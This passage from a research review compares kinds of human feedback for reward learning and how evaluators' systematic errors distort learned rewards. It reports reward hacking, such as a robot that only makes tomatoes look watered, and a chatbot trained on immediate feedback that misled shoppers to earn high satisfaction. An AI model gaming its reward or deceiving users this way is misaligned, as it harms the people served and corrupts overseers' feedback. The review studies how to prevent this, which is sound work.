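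Descriptions were the most robust to errors. In the HalfCheetah running task, policies trained on descriptions lost less performance than policies trained on most other kinds of feedback. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the rewards learned from descriptions also stayed closer to the true reward than those learned from ratings and comparisons. A likely reason is that a description scores a single kind of step, whereas a rating gives one total for up to 50 steps, and the learner has to divide that noisy total among them.

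Moderate errors sometimes improved the policy, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the learner from treating small differences as important, much as B-Pref's simulated evaluators did when they called close segments equal.

These results don't show that descriptions protect against systematic errors, because the simulated errors were random and, apart from the cut-off at the ends of a scale, favoured no direction. The program also produced descriptions by averaging the true reward over a group of states, which gives the learner almost exactly what it is trying to infer. A person would have to know what each state is worth to do the same. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice and call for studies with people to find realistic error levels. They also suggest that using several kinds of feedback could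 correct biases, but testing that would require simulating comparisons from a distorted reward and the other kinds of feedback from the true one.

### Similarity to the true reward and final performance

Across channels and environments, Metz and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between a learned reward's correlation with the true reward and the performance of the policy trained on it. On held-out data from the simulated walkers and runners, rewards learned from ratings, comparisons and both kinds of description correlated strongly with the true reward, while those learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less. In Ant, rewards with a high correlation led to mediocre policies. In Humanoid, some policies came close to expert performance with rewards that had a low correlation, especially those learned from demonstrations.

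The failures in Ant resemble the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments, where the learned reward ordered familiar behaviour well but gave high scores to unfamiliar behaviour. The successes in Humanoid are less surprising given Knox and colleagues' finding that the optimal advantage can differ greatly from the reward and still lead to the best policy. A reward learned from demonstrations may similarly score how expert each action looks. This study did not test either explanation directly.

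Combining all six channels had mixed results. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each channel and averaged their predictions, either equally or with more weight on predictions with lower uncertainty. In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single channel. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average channel and sometimes did worse. In preliminary tests, selected combinations did better than all six together.

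Weighting by certainty would not help against a consistent bias. Metz and colleagues estimated certainty from how closely the predictions of several versions of a channel's reward model matched. If all the versions are trained on answers that overrate finished-looking work, their predictions will match closely, and the biased channel will receive more weight.

### How quickly each channel narrows down the reward

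Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, asked how much each kind of feedback can reveal about a reward when the feedback contains no errors. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward looks for the smallest set of examples from which a learner can infer it. Larian and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal and contact with lava. Each error-free choice then rules out every set of weights under which the rejected behaviour would have been better.

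One simulation, in a small grid world with two features, drew between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback at random and measured how large a range of reward weights remained possible. Demonstrations left the smallest range for every amount of feedback, because a single demonstration shows that the chosen action beats the alternatives in every state along the way. With 15 to 20 pieces of feedback, comparisons left a range nearly as small. The ranges for corrections and emergency stops levelled off while they were still much wider.

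With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the range of possible rewards the most. The proof relies on the fact that every demonstration, correction or stop amounts to a preference for one trajectory over another. The full set of comparisons therefore includes all the information in the other kinds of feedback, plus comparisons they can't provide, such as those between two poor trajectories. The result assumes that people can compare any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places.

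Comparisons lose this advantage if they contain a systematic error. If the learner assumes that answers are error-free, a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learner can't separate the reward from the systematic error, even with unlimited comparisons.

Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough for another. If every route through a building crosses the same length of carpet, no feedback given there can show whether the robot should avoid carpet. In a second building, where some routes avoid it, this may decide which route is best. Their teaching method therefore works in three steps:

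1. It lists every distinct restriction on the weights that feedback in any of the training environments could provide.
2. It repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most restrictions not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover them all.
3. Within those environments, it picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

They tested this on 50 small grid worlds and 50 layouts with lava, holding out ten of each, and repeated everything ten times. The alternative drew the same number of pieces of feedback at random across environments. Policies trained on the rewards from the selected feedback lost no return in the held-out grid worlds and almost none in the lava layouts. Random feedback led to losses with every channel. The selected feedback also came from fewer environments:

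| Channel | Grid worlds, selected | Grid worlds, random | Lava layouts, selected | Lava layouts, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

When feedback was chosen at random in the lava layouts, emergency stops led to better policies than comparisons did. The stops came just before the robot entered lava, which affected the true reward most, while two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched. The behavior that feedback addresses can therefore matter more than the type of feedback.

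The method is a benchmark for what good teaching could achieve rather than a procedure people could follow, because the teacher has to know the exact weights to choose the feedback. A designer who knew them could program the reward directly. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

### Repairing a hand-written reward with comparisons

A hand-written reward can count as feedback. In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, the designer chooses it from the rewards they could have written because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The reward may be wrong in other situations, but the causes differ from those that mislead someone watching clips.

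*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons to correct a hand-written reward. The learned reward is the hand-written one plus a correction g, which a neural network computes for each step. A policy trains on the current reward, and evaluators compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates what people currently do. The algorithm then uses these comparisons to update g, and the cycle repeats.

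The loss that determines g has three parts. If g(A) is the sum of the corrections along trajectory A, then

loss = comparison loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)²

The λ₁ term penalizes any change to the scores of pairs that the hand-written reward orders as the evaluators do. For the other pairs, the λ₂ term penalizes changes to the score of the preferred trajectory, so the algorithm fixes a wrong order mainly by lowering the score of the rejected trajectory. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink during training, in case the hand-written reward has other kinds of faults.

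Suppose a hand-written reward gives 10 to a robot that only makes tomatoes look watered and 6 to one that waters some of them. Evaluators choose the real watering 88% of the time, which implies that its reward should be higher by 2. The algorithm could raise the score for real watering from 6 to 12 or lower the score for the fake from 10 to 4. Raising the score for real watering would also reward any wasted steps in the reference policy's trajectory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, without the two extra terms, the repaired reward scored the reference policy's poor actions too highly.

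They tested the method in four environments where a plausible reward is known to produce bad behaviour:

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
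| Controlling self-driving cars near a motorway | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

A program compared whole trajectories, choosing between them according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to their true returns. The researchers scaled each result so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1, and averaged over three random seeds. After two rounds of corrections, the method beat every alternative in three of the tasks and matched learning a reward from scratch in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in every task. One alternative was the method from *Residual Reward Models*, which also adds a learned correction but uses the ordinary comparison loss and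 doesn't compare against a reference policy.

The method's final policies outperformed the reference policies in all four tasks, and the method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was random. In the insulin task, however, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers based on regret, whereas the answers in the experiments were based on return and contained random errors. A further test increased the random errors, but none of the experiments included systematic errors.

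If evaluators make a systematic error, the method could damage a correct reward. Suppose the hand-written reward correctly puts A ahead of B by 2, and evaluators again add 3 to B because it looks finished. The algorithm treats the disagreement as the designer's mistake and lowers A's score by 3, which puts B ahead by 1. Averaging the designer's reward with the evaluators' answers would have kept A ahead by 0.5. This kind of repair is therefore a good choice when the evaluators are more reliable than the designer on the pairs where they disagree.

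## Other kinds of feedback from real people

Only studies with people can show whether another kind of feedback helps in practice. It might let people answer fewer questions, help the learner recover a known reward more accurately, or reduce a systematic error. A method can have one of these benefits without the others. For instance, it may learn twice as much from each answer and still learn the evaluators' bias.

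### What a reason adds to a choice

Suppose a feeding robot spills less food in clip A than in clip B, and also moves the spoon more gently. One candidate reward gives 2 for spilling less and nothing for gentleness, and another does the reverse. Both put A ahead by 2, so both predict that evaluators choose A with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and no number of choices between these two clips can distinguish them. But the two rewards would lead the robot to choose differently between a quick, clean movement and a gentle one that spills.

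The tie breaks if evaluators also say why they chose A. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, ask people to choose a clip and then name the feature most responsible for their preference. If dᵢ is the difference between the clips in feature i and wᵢ is the weight of that feature in the reward, the learner assumes that

P(person names feature i) = exp(β |wᵢ dᵢ|) / Σ exp(β |wⱼ dⱼ|)

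With β = 1, an evaluator mentions the spill with probability 0.88 under the first reward and 0.12 under the second. If the learner initially assigns equal probability to the two rewards, one mention of the spill raises the probability of the first reward to 88%, and two raise it to 98%.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving styles, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. Ten students each answered 20 questions with reasons and 20 without. The learner fitted one reward to each set, and the students compared the resulting driving in ten new situations. In 74% of cases, they preferred the car trained with reasons. Twenty questions with reasons give up to 40 answers, so some of the gain comes from asking for more. The students didn't seem to mind the extra work, and rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness.

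Unexpectedly, people in a small pilot study chose between clips more accurately when they also had to name a feature, with an average β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For two clips whose returns differ by 0.5, this raises the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. Most participants thought that naming a feature helped them compare. But the questions may also have been easier, because the algorithm picks clips that differ in only a few features when people must also name one. In either case, the higher β reflects fewer random errors.

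### Features that people mention, and features they don't

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) models evaluators as teachers who mention only what matters. In its mushroom-choosing example, people say which of two mushrooms they prefer, which colour, size and other features they prefer, and which features decided their choice. The learner fits the mushroom preferences and the feature preferences with equal weight. It then treats any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant and generates further comparisons on that basis.

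Suppose mushroom A scores 0 for poison and 1 for size, while B scores 10 and 2. Someone prefers A and says poison was the reason. The algorithm swaps the sizes and records that this person would also prefer a mushroom that scores 0 and 2 to one that scores 10 and 1. If there are six features and the person mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination turns one answer into as many as 32 comparisons.

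Thirty-six people took part in the user study, 12 for each type of question. The researchers gave them the rewards, taught them to calculate how tasty a mushroom was, and asked each person 30 questions, five for each of six rewards. The full method recovered the rewards more accurately than choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered. The researchers had found the same advantage with simulated people who made no errors. The method can therefore help even when there are no mistakes to correct, because it gets more information out of each example.

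Participants who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.02). They were also more frustrated and took longer. Participants who compared every feature and also described the important ones did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than the mushroom-only group, or take significantly longer. This is odd, since their task included all the same feature comparisons. With 12 different people in each group, it may be due to chance.

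Assuming that evaluators don't care about the features they leave unmentioned can also introduce a systematic error. Suppose clip A is better by 3 because it spills less and by another 1 because it is gentler, but the evaluator mentions only the spill. The algorithm then swaps the clips' gentleness values and adds a comparison in which B is gentler but A still wins. The original comparison raises the learned value of gentleness and the added one lowers it, so the best fit gives gentleness no value. If people usually mention only their main reason, the learned reward will consistently undervalue their lesser ones. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only the values that occur in a given pair, rather than assuming that the feature never matters.

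*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons less directly. Evaluators watched pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot, picked one clip from each pair, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A neural network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The reasons shape the network's internal representation of a clip, but the method doesn't require the reward to rise with clearance when people tick "safe clearance".

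The dataset contained 350 labelled pairs, but Nayak and colleagues don't report how many people labelled them. They trained policies on the task's own reward plus the human reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2. Three judges then compared matched trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. The table also includes regularisation, a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards that needs no further information from people.

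| Human reward learned from | Reached goal, weight 0.1 | Judges' preference | Reached goal, weight 0.2 | Judges' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Using reasons as well as choices clearly worked better than using choices alone, but regularisation without reasons worked at least as well. Adding reasons to a regularised network helped on one measure and made no difference or did harm on the others. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the network from overfitting a small dataset, which a simple penalty does with less effort.

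### Do people know their own reasons?

All these methods assume that the reason a person gives is what led to the choice. But people may choose on an overall impression and find a reason afterwards. Suppose an evaluator prefers B because it looks finished, but B is also slightly faster, and the evaluator gives speed as the reason. If the learner initially assigns equal probability to the evaluator valuing speed and valuing a finished look, the stated reason can raise the probability of speed to 88%, by the same arithmetic as before. The learned reward will then favour speed even in trajectories that don't look finished, so the stated reason has made the reward worse.

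A candid answer would have the opposite effect. If evaluators say they chose B because the robot had finished, a designer who knows that it hadn't can discount that choice. The reason would then give the designer information about the bias that choices alone can't.

There is little evidence on which of these happens more often. In the pilot by Basu and colleagues, the features people named fitted the rewards the researchers had estimated for them far better than random answers would. The estimated β was about 3.8, so if one of two features contributed 0.5 more to the difference between the clips, people would name it 87% of the time. This suggests that people don't entirely make up their reasons, but an estimated reward can contain the same bias as the reasons. The mushroom study can't show which is more common, because participants took their reasons from the reward they had been given.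 Nayak and colleagues didn't test whether the ticked reasons had influenced the choices.

Asking for a reason might also change the choice, since, as Ghafouri and colleagues pointed out, people sometimes form an opinion while answering. Someone who expects to justify a choice may prefer the clip that is easier to defend.

### Remarks about a single clip

Naming a feature requires a list of features to choose from. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, instead show people one clip and let them type a remark such as "move faster". The method turns remarks into a reward as follows:

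1. Before anyone gives feedback, the researchers collect pairs of clips with sentences that describe how the second clip differs from the first.
2. Two neural networks learn to represent clips and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a slow clip gives roughly the numbers for a faster one.
3. When a person comments on a clip, the algorithm adds the remark to the clip and obtains an imaginary, improved clip.
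4. It fits a reward under which the person prefers the improved clip to the original, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. It also assumes that the person prefers the improved clip to those that other remarks would have produced, since the person could have made any of those remarks instead.

Suppose "move farther from the stove" and "move faster" each change one feature by 1. Two candidate rewards both give distance a weight of 2, but the first gives speed a weight of 1 and the second gives it a weight of 3. If someone asks for more distance, step 4 can't distinguish the rewards, because both predict a preference for the improved clip with probability σ(2) = 0.88. In step 5, the probability that more distance beats more speed is σ(1) = 0.73 under the first reward and σ(−1) = 0.27 under the second, so the request favors the first. But step 5 is misleading if people mention what is easiest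 to put into words rather than what would help most.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan, at whatever speed they liked. Each gave 20 remarks and 20 comparisons; half started with remarks and half with comparisons. After every five answers, they rated the clip that scored highest under the learned reward. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with remarks (p < 0.05), and scores in a later survey were 23.9% higher.

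Remarks took 11.3% less time per answer than comparisons, including typing, because people had only one clip to watch. Nine participants found remarks time-efficient, while one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for remarks. The participants knew which method they were using, so their survey answers may partly reflect how much they enjoyed talking to a robot.

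The average rating also fell between the fifth and the tenth remark. Yang, Jun and colleagues suggest that this was chance, or that people were more lenient at first. If leniency was the cause, the ratings reflect the raters' changing standards as well as the quality of the learned reward.

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to choose which clip to show next. In another study with ten people, this raised survey scores by 8.31%, but the improvement in ratings was not statistically significant. The 20 questions drew on only 32 clips, so random selection covered many of the same clips.

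The learner can also misinterpret remarks. In two simulated tasks, its representations of test sentences pointed in the right direction about 83 to 85% of the time. If it misinterprets a phrase the same way every time, it adds a systematic error that the person didn't make. Its vocabulary comes from the initial training data, which for the real robot described speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. Hirota and colleagues note that the method doesn't yet handle ordinary remarks such as "Be careful around that stove", because they don't specify a particular change.

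### Ratings

Ratings can show that two clips are both bad, which a comparison between them cannot. Christiano and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use ratings, but only their order. Their algorithm draws one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by their return under the learned reward, and minimises the average squared difference between ranks and ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the learned reward ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

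An earlier method pushed all clips with the same rating towards the same return, which can rule out the true reward. Kharyal and colleagues prove that their method avoids this problem. If the ratings contain no errors, the rewards that fit best are exactly those that order the rating levels correctly.

Eight people rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. The session took about an hour, and participants put their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers trained a separate reward on 100 ratings from each person and scored the resulting policies on the task's own reward. The average return was 1,410 for the hopping robot, compared with 724 for the earlier rating method, and −27.7 for the arm, compared with −44.6. No group gave comparisons, so although the new method learned better from ratings than the earlier one, the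 study doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons.

People could choose how many rating levels to use, and they chose between 4 and 12. Some levels contained a single clip. These differences are harmless if each person has their own reward model, but pooling the raw ratings would distort the learned reward. A 3 is the best possible rating from someone who uses the levels 0 to 3, but a poor one from someone who uses 0 to 11. If the first person happens to rate mostly slow clips and the second mostly fast ones, the learned reward will favor speed.

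Participants also often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people have preferences that the task's reward leaves out. The ratings could also be inconsistent, like the chatbot scores that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. Whatever the cause, policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

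The researchers also analysed errors in ratings. If they ignore the effect of how the clips are sampled, the loss is smallest when a clip's rank equals its average rating. Suppose clip A deserves a 3 and clip B a 2. If raters err by one level in either direction equally often, the averages are still 3 and 2. If they add 1.5 to B on average because it looks finished, B's average rises to 3.5, above A's. As with comparisons, frequent random errors therefore don't change the order of the clips, but a large enough systematic error does.

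### Corrections to the robot or to its surroundings

People can also correct a robot by moving its arm, but a correction usually changes several things at once. Suppose the arm passes over a laptop with a cup beside it, and someone drags the arm away from both. This correction fits a reward for avoiding the laptop and a reward for avoiding the cup equally well. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that people leave the robot's path as it is and move the laptop instead. Because the cup also stays in place, only the laptop can explain the change.

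In this method, a person gives a trace, which is a series of positions that runs from bad to acceptable. The learner fits a cost function that decreases along each trace. The positions can be those of the robot or of an object in a virtual scene. Moving an object in the virtual scene can also express preferences that no movement of the robot can, such as keeping a cup on the table away from a laptop.

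When the cup was beside the laptop, all the models trained on robot corrections gave a high cost to the area around both objects, although only the laptop mattered. A model built around the distances between the robot and each object learned a cost close to the correct one from edits that moved the laptop away. With the same edits, two models that had to learn such relations marked too wide an area as costly, and an earlier method didn't learn the connection with the laptop at all. The edits contained the necessary information, but the learner also needed a suitable representation of the scene.

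Ngui and colleagues made the traces themselves, without outside participants, and knew what the robot was supposed to learn. An ordinary user might also move the cup to tidy the table, or push the robot out of habit. The researchers plan a user study to see which kind of correction people choose.

### Demonstrations after the robot explains its uncertainty

Demonstrations show what people do, which may not be what they want. Basu and colleagues cite their own earlier driving study, in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do but preferred one that drove more defensively. People may also lack the skill to do what they want, like the players who crashed in the spacecraft-landing study by Hong and colleagues.

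Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with lapses of attention. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The learner assumes that the probability of demonstrating trajectory τ is proportional to

exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i in the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the demonstrations. A value of 4 with attention of 0.25 looks the same as a value of 1 with attention of 1. If attention is zero, demonstrations contain no information about the value, however many the person gives.

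The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated policies that either pursue or ignore the feature. If the observed variation is four times as likely when the feature is ignored, and both cases seemed equally likely at first, there is an 80% chance that the person wasn't attending to it. The robot then tells the person, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it fits the reward, it weights each set of demonstrations more heavily for the features the person was attending to.

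Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people who taught a real robot arm. Targeted questions recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or collecting more data. People also gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation than after no guidance or after only watching what the robot had learned. The study did not test these demonstrations against comparisons of clips.

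This method comes closest to removing a systematic error, because it gets new information about what the person pays attention to instead of more demonstrations with the same gap. However, the robot asks only about features that a language model selects as relevant to the task, so it may never ask about an unusual concern. Its question might also suggest an answer. Someone who didn't care about the laptop may start avoiding it out of politeness because the robot brought it up, and the method would then learn a preference the person doesn't have.

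### More information or less systematic error?

The table sorts the results by the kind of improvement they show and marks those that come only from simulation or from the researchers' own feedback.

| Study | Compared with | More learned per question or minute | Better recovery of a known reward | Less systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, named features | Comparisons | Yes | In simulation | Not tested |
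| Peng and colleagues, feature comparisons | Comparisons | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Nayak and colleagues, ticked reasons | Comparisons | No clear gain over regularisation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yang, Jun and colleagues, remarks | Comparisons | Yes | In simulation | Not tested |
| Kharyal and colleagues, ratings | Earlier rating method | Not tested against comparisons | Yes | Not tested |
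| Ngui and colleagues, scene edits | Robot corrections | Not tested | Researchers' own edits | Confusion between objects, researchers' own edits |
| Merker and colleagues, explained demonstrations | Other ways of collecting demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Lapses of attention in demonstrations |

None of the seven methods has been shown to reduce a systematic error in people's comparisons. Two address a persistent error in another kind of feedback, and only Merker and colleagues tested theirs with participants.

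Such a reduction would be hard to see in most of these studies because of how they measure success. In the studies of driving, remarks and ticked reasons, people judged the final behaviour by watching it. People who overrate finished-looking work when they teach will probably overrate it again when they judge the result, so a robot that has learned their bias will score well. The mushroom and rating studies had an independent standard, but the researchers explained it to the participants beforehand.

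When the true reward is known, collecting more answers can separate the two kinds of benefit. The advantage of reasons over bare choices should shrink as the number of choices grows if reasons only add information, but some of it should remain if they correct a systematic error. The mushroom study had at most 60 choices per reward from each group, too few to tell. A more direct test would be to find pairs that most people get wrong, ask for reasons or corrections on those same pairs, and check whether the reasons or corrections are wrong in the same direction. If they are, combining them with comparisons wouldn't help.

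## Changing what evaluators see and what they are asked

Asking evaluators for reasons, remarks and corrections yields more information, but it doesn't help if they have misjudged what happened. Another approach is to keep asking for comparisons but give evaluators more to judge by, such as a clearer question, facts about what happened next, or a list of possible faults.

### Getting people to answer as the algorithm assumes

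Most reward-learning methods assume that people compare clips by partial return, but in the delivery study people came closer to comparing them by segment regret. A designer can reduce this mismatch by changing the model to fit people or by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried changing people's answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), using the same delivery game. Because they again taught participants the prices, they knew which clip each model predicted participants would prefer.

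They tried three changes, each with its own control group:

- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret while they compared. Nobody told them to use these figures.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then compared 50 new pairs without seeing any figures.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which aims at partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which aims at regret.

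The percentages in the table are the shares of answers that matched the model, first for the control group and then for the group with the change. The last column shows whether the reward learned with that model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's answers did.

| Change | Model aimed at | People (change / control) | Answers matching the model | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
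| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
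| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the true reward, and a designer who already had the true reward wouldn't need comparisons. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the groups saw different pairs. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 46% of the partial return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. These pairs are probably easier, because $50 is often at stake. The difference in pairs can't explain the whole effect, however. Even if the control group's answers had matched the model on every such pair, giving that group the same mix of pairs as the other groups would have raised its overall match only to about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret.

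Training evaluators requires the true reward only for the practice game. The training brought their answers closer to both models, but the reward learned with partial return got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the undetermined constant was the cause, since the clips came from random driving and few showed a van reaching its destination early. When they added 50 pairs that did show this, with answers calculated from the true prices, learning with partial return improved for every group. So making answers fit the assumed model better is not enough if the pairs people see don't determine the reward under that model.

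In the follow-up, people trained on the delivery game compared clips of a spaceship in a game with different prices. Those trained on partial return applied it to the new game, but those trained on regret answered no differently from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. On a seven-point scale, the regret group found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2) and rated their ability to work out the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0). They agreed with the rule more than the partial return group did, so they seem to have accepted it without being able to apply it. The control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, which also left less room for improvement. The reward learned from the regret group's answers still improved, so something other than a closer match to regret, possibly chance, must explain that gain.

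Of the two new questions, only the one about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect on answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a good decision can turn out badly. If entering a tunnel was the right decision but the van comes out on top of a sheep, the path has no regret even though the van's prospects are much worse. With ten people per group, the question about decision-making again had no significant effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by how the van's prospects had changed. It had no significant effect on how well answers matched that criterion, but it made them match regret significantly better. Designers therefore need to test a wording before relying on it.

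These results are less certain than the table makes them look. The significance tests treat every answer as independent, although in most groups all the answers came from nine or ten people. The comparisons of learned rewards were read from charts and not tested for significance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced many participants who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment. The trained groups answered a different question from their control group, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the wording may explain part of the effect attributed to training.

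### Does this fit people to the algorithm?

One objection to teaching people to answer as an algorithm expects is that the algorithm is supposed to learn from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. In their example, someone can believe both that winning a lottery is better than losing and that buying a ticket is a bad decision, and the question determines which belief a comparison reveals. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer, because the two together contain more information than either alone.

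The reply is sound when evaluators understand which question they are answering. But the experiments can't show that people's values stay the same, because participants were applying prices they had just learned. The partial return rule also seems to have gone against people's judgement. Participants trained on it in the delivery game rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. People comparing backflips by a rule they don't fully accept might return to their own standard, and the learner would then apply the wrong rule when interpreting some of their answers.

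Even if this worked completely, it would correct only the learner's assumption about how people choose. Evaluators can still overrate trajectories that look finished, whether they are asked about outcomes or decisions.

### Judging after the consequences

Some errors occur because evaluators have to predict what will happen after the behaviour they are judging. A shopper who has just talked to a chatbot is pleased to hear that a cheap television has the required resolution, and finds out only later that it doesn't. If the shopper gives feedback straight after the conversation, the chatbot can earn a higher reward by raising false hopes. *RLHS* proposes to let evaluators see a simulated outcome first:

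1. A shopper with a fixed requirement talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. After each conversation, the shopper buys one of three products or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for instance whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The evaluator compares the two shops in the light of those outcomes.
5. Training then proceeds as usual, with or without a separate reward model.

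The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The simulation makes evaluators' beliefs more accurate, whereas in belief-aware learning the learner corrects for their false beliefs.

The paper also has a theorem about how far ahead evaluators need to see. If they see N steps of the consequences, the difference in return on which they base their choice is off by at most

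γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 when N = 0, 1.1 when N = 20 and 0.05 when N = 50. The theorem assumes that evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the consequences they see are the true ones.

In the experiments, a large language model played both the shopper and the evaluator and produced 11,000 comparisons for each task. The researchers scored a purchase as −1 if the product failed the requirement, and otherwise as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. In one setting, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the purchases scored −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the purchases scored 0.18. When the small model behind the chatbot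 simulated the outcomes instead, the simulations were less accurate, but the purchases still scored 0.12.

Next, 200 people shopped with chatbots trained in one of the two ways. They rated the service from 1 to 5 right after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
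|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one was much worse for its customers. They rated the two differently once they knew the outcome. This is good evidence that knowing the outcome makes people's judgements more accurate, and that the policy trained with hindsight was better.

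But a language model supplied the training comparisons, not people. In a separate check, a majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as the model in each of the ten scenarios tested. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement between the majority and the model could be as low as about 70%. The people in the main study also learned the real features of what they had bought, so the study did not test whether evaluators would trust a simulated outcome or notice when it was wrong.

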